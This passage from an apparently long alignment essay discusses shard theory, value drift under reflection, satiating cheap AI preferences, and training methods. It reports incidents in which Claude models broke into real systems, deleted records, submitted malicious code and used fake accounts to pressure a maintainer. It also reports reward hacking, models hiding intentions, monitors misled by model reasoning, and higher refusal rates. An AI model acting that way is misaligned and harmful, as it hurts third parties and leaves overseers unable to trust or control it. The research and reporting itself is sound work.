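An agent may also change the values it starts with. In response to Udell's argument, Byrnes objected that an AI might make itself more coherent by erasing some of its desires, possibly including those people depend on. People who want to stop craving junk food or being selfish try to change their own desires this way, and they manage it with ordinary tricks for breaking habits.

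Developers could try to give the AI a strong preference for keeping its other desires. Byrnes thought this was promising but not yet a reason for optimism, partly because such a preference would be hard to train. Trainers can guess what an AI is thinking about when it looks at a diamond and reward it at the right moment, but they would need powerful tools for reading its internal activity to tell when it is thinking about its own preferences.

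Turner's diamond plan relies on the agent mainly wanting diamonds and therefore rejecting any new preferences that would lead it to produce fewer of them. This protects the agent's dominant value, but gives much less protection to a value with a weight of 0.1. Turner says that being strong in one setting isn't enough for a value to last. It probably has to be active in many situations, including when the agent is reflecting.

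A commenter on Soares's critique expected reflection to favour the few values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power. When the commenter sees ice cream, they feel an urge to eat it, but they don't consider eating it morally important, and they plan around the urge. An AI might come to see its safety training the same way.

Another participant suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could prompt the agent to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. That might work, but it might also teach the agent which conclusion to report, much as OpenAI's penalties taught a model to hide its intentions.

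Human experience is hard to interpret as evidence on this question. One critic of shard theory imagined a kind person who combines "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" into a single utilitarian theory, then turns to extremism in its name. A defender replied that this is rare even among philosophically minded people, because their existing values steer them away from it. The critic thought it was rare because most people don't take their philosophy seriously, and expected that a superintelligence would. Both explanations fit the fact that most people with unusual moral theories live fairly ordinary lives.

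### Values that only resemble kindness

The resource example assumes that the agent's 0.1 really is for human welfare. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues that rewarding kind behaviour may produce something other than kindness. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read could have done the same.

Soares also thinks human kindness has many adjustable details, such as how far to adopt another person's goals, how long to be patient, and which kinds of cheating to notice. A very different mind would probably set these details differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. He suspects empathy relies on people modelling others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI without that overlap might never develop empathy from the same experiences.

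Reflection could then enlarge small differences. Suppose an AI is kind only when it can see a smiling person. If it noticed this, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might decide that the kindness was a quirk and remove it. Soares concedes that each of his specific examples is implausible, but he argues that slightly different ways of resolving such conflicts can lead to very different behaviour.

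The argument about empathy is weaker for language models because they learn from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a model could acquire something close to human kindness as part of a character, without a human brain. This doesn't tell us what that character would do if it could rewrite itself.

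People also disagree about how much a nearly right value is worth. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good.

Commenters on his earlier critique argued over the same comparison. One asked whether people will really stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful, just because they also value things like curiosity. Another replied that people with more education and income already have fewer children, that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and that a population below replacement level eventually dies out. The first answered that almost no one in rich countries is giving up parenthood for the sake of education. In terms of the resource example, reproduction still gets a share, but that share has shrunk as people have found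 more ways to satisfy their other desires. This is some evidence against the hope that a minority value will keep its share as an agent becomes more capable.

Turner is less worried about small errors because he thinks human values consist of thousands of small preferences, and that losing one is rarely a disaster. Someone who likes coffee and someone who doesn't won't become bitter enemies after enough reflection. But those two people share almost all their other values, which may not be true of a person and an AI.

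A little kindness from an AI might be enough for people to survive, even if it is not enough for a good future. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* recounts that Christiano found it plausible that AI would be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals, while Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would not leave Earth even a little sunlight. The third row of the table shows the kind of agent Christiano's view requires. If 0.11 units is enough to keep Earth habitable, an agent that cares about people a little and wants unlimited paperclips would still spare them, but it would not if its concern for people were linear.

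Byrnes takes a position between these two. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he sets the modest standard of a future "much better than the world today" and says he doesn't know whether his plan would meet it.

Some good values, like the refusals that Carlsmith relies on, block actions and don't claim any resources. Partial success with these values is less reassuring, because a refusal that any strong enough desire can override may fail when it is needed.

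### Satisfying the unintended values

In the fourth row of the table, people do well because a small amount nearly satisfies the agent's other value. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, proposes using this deliberately. If a model wants a high score from its grader, developers can give it one, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Mallen compares such a desire to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would steal if it were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to let people eat without stealing.

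Developers would first measure how large a reward is enough. They would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of the outcome it most prefers among those they can easily provide. They would adjust the reward until the model was roughly indifferent between the two options, then provide that reward on every real task unless they caught the model undermining their control.

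A model whose only desires are easy to satisfy would then try to take over only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep satisfying them. It would need a chance of more than 99% if it were certain they will, but only about 79% if it were 80% confident. Developers therefore have to keep their promises, even in experiments.

Mallen thinks the benefit is greatest for work that people can't easily check, such as safety research. A hungry dog obeys its trainer when obedience is the best way to get food, but not when the trainer can't see it or when it has found some spilled food. In the same way, a model that chases a score may neglect the task when it can get the score by other means, while a model that no longer needs to chase the score might put more effort into the task itself.

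That depends on the agent's other motives. Suppose 90% of a model's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a long-term ambition for power. If developers satisfy the 90%, the ambition would still largely drive the model's behavior, though the model would be reluctant to risk losing what developers give it by getting caught. Developers would need good evidence that almost none of the model's unwanted motives are ambitious, which is harder to get than evidence that a few are easy to satisfy.

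A model may also conceal its easily satisfied preferences. When Mallen explained the proposal to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered a $50 charity donation, it generally denied having such preferences. It accepted the donation in one of two trials and refused to choose in the other. Satisfied models might put in less effort. Retraining could restore that effort, but it might teach them to want more. Mallen doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

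Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) suggests that developers choose in advance a harmless, easily satisfied form of reward-seeking. They would try to ensure that any reward hacking during training strengthened this motivation, which they could then satisfy once the model was in use.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with such a desire, and then on 200 programming problems in which it decided to cheat. In the model's instructions, they told it that its desire was unsatisfied during reinforcement learning and satisfied on new problems. The experiment tests whether developers can switch off a desire they planted themselves, which is easier than finding and satisfying one that arose by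 accident.

### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers could test Udell's argument by training agents on two goals, as Brown and Young did with coloured shapes, then giving each agent budgets of different sizes to divide between the goals. The argument gains support if the weaker goal's share stays roughly constant as the budget grows, and loses support if that share falls towards zero. Training agents with 1%, 5% or 10% of the rewards coming from the weaker goal would show whether it disappears below some threshold.

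Testing reflection requires agents that can influence their own values, for example by choosing their next round of training or writing instructions for a successor. The test should run for many rounds, because small losses add up. If a value kept 95% of its weight each round, only about 36% would be left after 20 rounds. Researchers should also start copies with the same values and have them resolve conflicts between those values in different ways. The copies will end up with very different values if Soares is right, but if Turner is right, any strong value active during reflection will survive in most of them.

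One commenter on Soares's critique proposed something similar on a much larger scale, with a million AIs trained on different rewards to care about diamonds, bananas and chairs. Researchers would use the results to design the next batch, and would delete or freeze individual shards to see what changed. The main weakness, which the commenter recognised, is that the agents that seemed best might only be better liars. Researchers would therefore need reliable ways to read an agent's values from its internals, as well as behavioural tests. Even then, a bad result would be more informative than a good one. If weak values vanish in simple agents that can barely modify themselves, there is little reason to expect them to last in a superintelligence. But if they survive in simple agents, that wouldn't show they would last in a superintelligence that can rewrite itself completely.

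## How do developers instil values now, and how reliably?

Commercial language models get their values in stages. A model first learns to predict text, much of it about people and some of it about AI. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, usually guided by a written description of how it should act, and use reinforcement learning to improve its coding, mathematics and other skills. Later stages can change or remove values that formed in earlier ones.

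### Reading about AI

Turner worries that models may act out stereotypes about AI that they learn in the first stage. Descriptions of AI as deceptive or reward-seeking could become self-fulfilling before a model receives any reward, so a better reward function wouldn't prevent this.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this worry on Anthropic's models in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set of documents describing Claude as always aiming for what the user meant, and another describing it as driven to maximise reward and often cheating. Neither set demonstrated cheating. The team trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as cheating.

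| Model | Hacks before | After documents about a cheating Claude | After documents about an honest Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, one of the most capable tested | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models each broke the pattern in one direction. The documents also affected how often the XL model reasoned about earning reward. It did so in 0.5% of its answers before training, which rose to 7.3% after training on documents about a cheating Claude and to 2.2% after training on documents about an honest one. Hu and colleagues think the second rise occurred because some of the documents about an honest Claude described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. A developer who uses such documents to encourage honesty may be teaching the model to be honest to earn reward.

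Realistic assistant training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. Milder effects, such as flattery, sometimes persisted in weaker form, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on example answers. In a further experiment, the models showed very little reward-seeking after assistant training. The team then rewarded them for hacking, and the models that had been trained on documents about Claude cheating became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. A test between those two stages could have missed much of the documents' effect.

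Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary. They used 92 million tokens (word fragments) of text about an honest Claude and 150 million about a cheating one, which is far more concentrated than anything a model would normally read. The training also made the models somewhat less capable. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found an effect that later training weakened but did not remove.

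### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for OpenAI's models. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies less on rules and more on explaining the reasons behind them.

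Written principles or specifications affect a model only when developers turn them into training data or a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes several ways to do this. In constitutional AI, which dates from 2022, a model criticises its own answer against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers, then reward it for answers that a model judges to fit the principles. In deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason through a written safety specification before it answers, which improved its behaviour on unfamiliar safety questions.

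The principles can be short. Kundu and colleagues found in 2023 that "do what's best for humanity" partly addressed problems that nobody had listed. That principle resembles the wish "do what I should wish for", which Yudkowsky thought safe only if a genie already shared the wisher's standards. A language model has at least learned what those standards are, so a short principle can refer to them.

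Explaining a principle may also work better than demonstrating it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents that explained the reasons for good conduct. These models did better on new alignment tests than models trained only on examples of good conduct, and some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Character training applies similar methods to lasting traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. In a version Anthropic described in 2024, the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers each one several times, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. A preference model trained on those rankings then supplies the reward. Marks and colleagues argue that later training refines one character out of the many a model can simulate. If so, rewarding a few of that character's traits could change the model's behaviour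 in many other situations.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour did when other researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote a difficult conversation for each pairing of trait and domain, with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A baseline model got the same amount of training, all on OpenAI's standard mixture.

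The team then ran 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that others had built independently of the new data. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model was significantly worse on three. In one example, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asks for calming films. The baseline just lists films, while the trait-trained model also warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and suggests seeing a doctor or pharmacist first.

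In the most striking run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (1 is perfect), although none of the health conversations had taught it about unit tests.

A control experiment shows that the reward mattered as well as the situations. The team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This control model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven.

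Part of the gain came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when the team counted only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics and coding.

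The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations. The trait-trained model scored higher on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. These evaluations differ from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the model was recognising tests. The smaller gain may still be a better guide to what users would notice.

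### How well the gains last

The team then tried to undo the training by telling the models to play a medical adviser who gives bad guidance. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to be a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't just made the model ignore its instructions.

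They also finetuned models to give bad medical advice:

| Evaluation | Fall in score, model before reinforcement learning | Fall in score, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that long ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model's habits just as hard to change. They also warn that a method for entrenching good traits could be used to entrench bad ones.

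The results complicate the idea that learned values are tied to particular contexts. If honesty about medicines and honesty about unit tests were separate shards, practising one shouldn't do much for the other. But the traits aren't a single quality either. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107, so a model that does well on one evaluation can still do badly on another.

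### Models that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during security tests in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

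| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
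| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated party's system | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after trying to abandon the task | Treated the systems as part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that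 the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a model's monitors. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a separate incident in July. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real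 software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated security tests that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. These rates probably overstate how common the behaviour is, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every run where a model did serious harm, its output also correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

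The problem also occurs in ordinary software work. In tasks that no model could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four earlier frontier models as coding assistants on safety research, though two of them often refused the work.

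### A training choice that Anthropic regrets

Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found a decision that probably made the model worse. The company had built early versions of what it calls alignment environments. In one kind, developers make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

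Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version.

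It now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of alignment environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with the wider range of environments about 2.8.

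### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied why the model had attacked the software project during the UK institute's test. Long tasks involve more text than a model can process at once, so it periodically works from a summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the situation.

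When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5's responses more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. The model still attacked in every sample when they added 16. After they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

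Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked. This may be real progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, which could explain part of the improvement. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be very informative.

### Mistaken beliefs, divided values or reward-seeking?

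A mistaken belief explains Opus 4.7's attack fairly well. It thought the company was part of the exercise, and when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse in this way, because it acted the same even when the evidence changed its answers. It may have correctly suspected that the replays were simulated, and simply repeated the summary when asked. But the original attack took place on the real internet, and many of its reasons for thinking otherwise were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files.

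Shard theory offers a different explanation. A direct question about harm resembles the conversations in which developers teach models to consider harm, but a difficult task that has run for hours is more like coding practice, where persistence earns reward. During such a task, concern for other people might have much less influence on what the model does, even though the model can still express that concern when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

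Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that Anthropic's researchers suspect a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions lead it to treat its course as already approved. This is compatible with shard theory, since those notes are part of the context. But after the fact, shard theory could explain almost any gap between what a model says and what it does. The theory would have better support if practice at weighing harm during long tasks closed the gap and the same amount of practice in short conversations didn't.

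Reward-seeking could also produce this behaviour, because graders in training reward finished tasks. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for milder biased reasoning and found it in 2–3% of episodes. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken a rule, and in another 16% it guessed what the answer key contained. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack its rewards, and that version carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs. None of the released models did so.

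However, the milder biased reasoning didn't become more common during training, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5 was thinking about a grader when it attacked real systems. The "DO NOT ATTACK" result is consistent with both obedience and reward-seeking, because an obedient model would stop because it was told to, and a reward-seeker would stop because a forbidden solution probably earns nothing. Researchers could distinguish the two with Højmark's method, by convincing one copy of the model that graders accept out-of-scope solutions but developers object to them, and another copy of the reverse.

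The evidence on Mythos 5 fits a strong drive to finish the task better than an honest mistake. It is still unknown whether the model's goal was to complete the task or to get the score.

### Specifying an objective or shaping an agent

In reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, developers still largely specify an objective. They write tests, the model trains against them for a long time, and it can learn a habit of exploiting their flaws. Reward models and rubrics have the same weakness when training optimises heavily against them. Training on documents about AI shapes the agent instead, because it changes the agent's behaviour without scoring its actions. Inoculation prompting also shapes the agent, because it changes what the model learns from a flawed reward without changing the reward itself.

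A constitution only has to produce good feedback on the conversations that come up in training, although it looks like an attempt to write down what people want and developers use it to grade answers. Turner accepted the same weaker requirement for his diamond plan. OpenAI's trait training works the same way. Its criteria for a conversation about medicines don't mention unit tests, and the developers rely on the model to generalise. The control experiment shows that they still have to reward the right thing in the training conversations.

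Alignment environments are the purest example of shaping by reinforcement. The grading rule is very simple and rewards the model for stopping when the task is impossible. It is harder to decide which impossible tasks to include, how many, and when. Steiner said nobody knew how to make choices of this kind. Anthropic had to make them for Mythos 5 even though it couldn't predict all the effects, and it couldn't confidently distinguish the two versions using the alignment tests it ran at the time.
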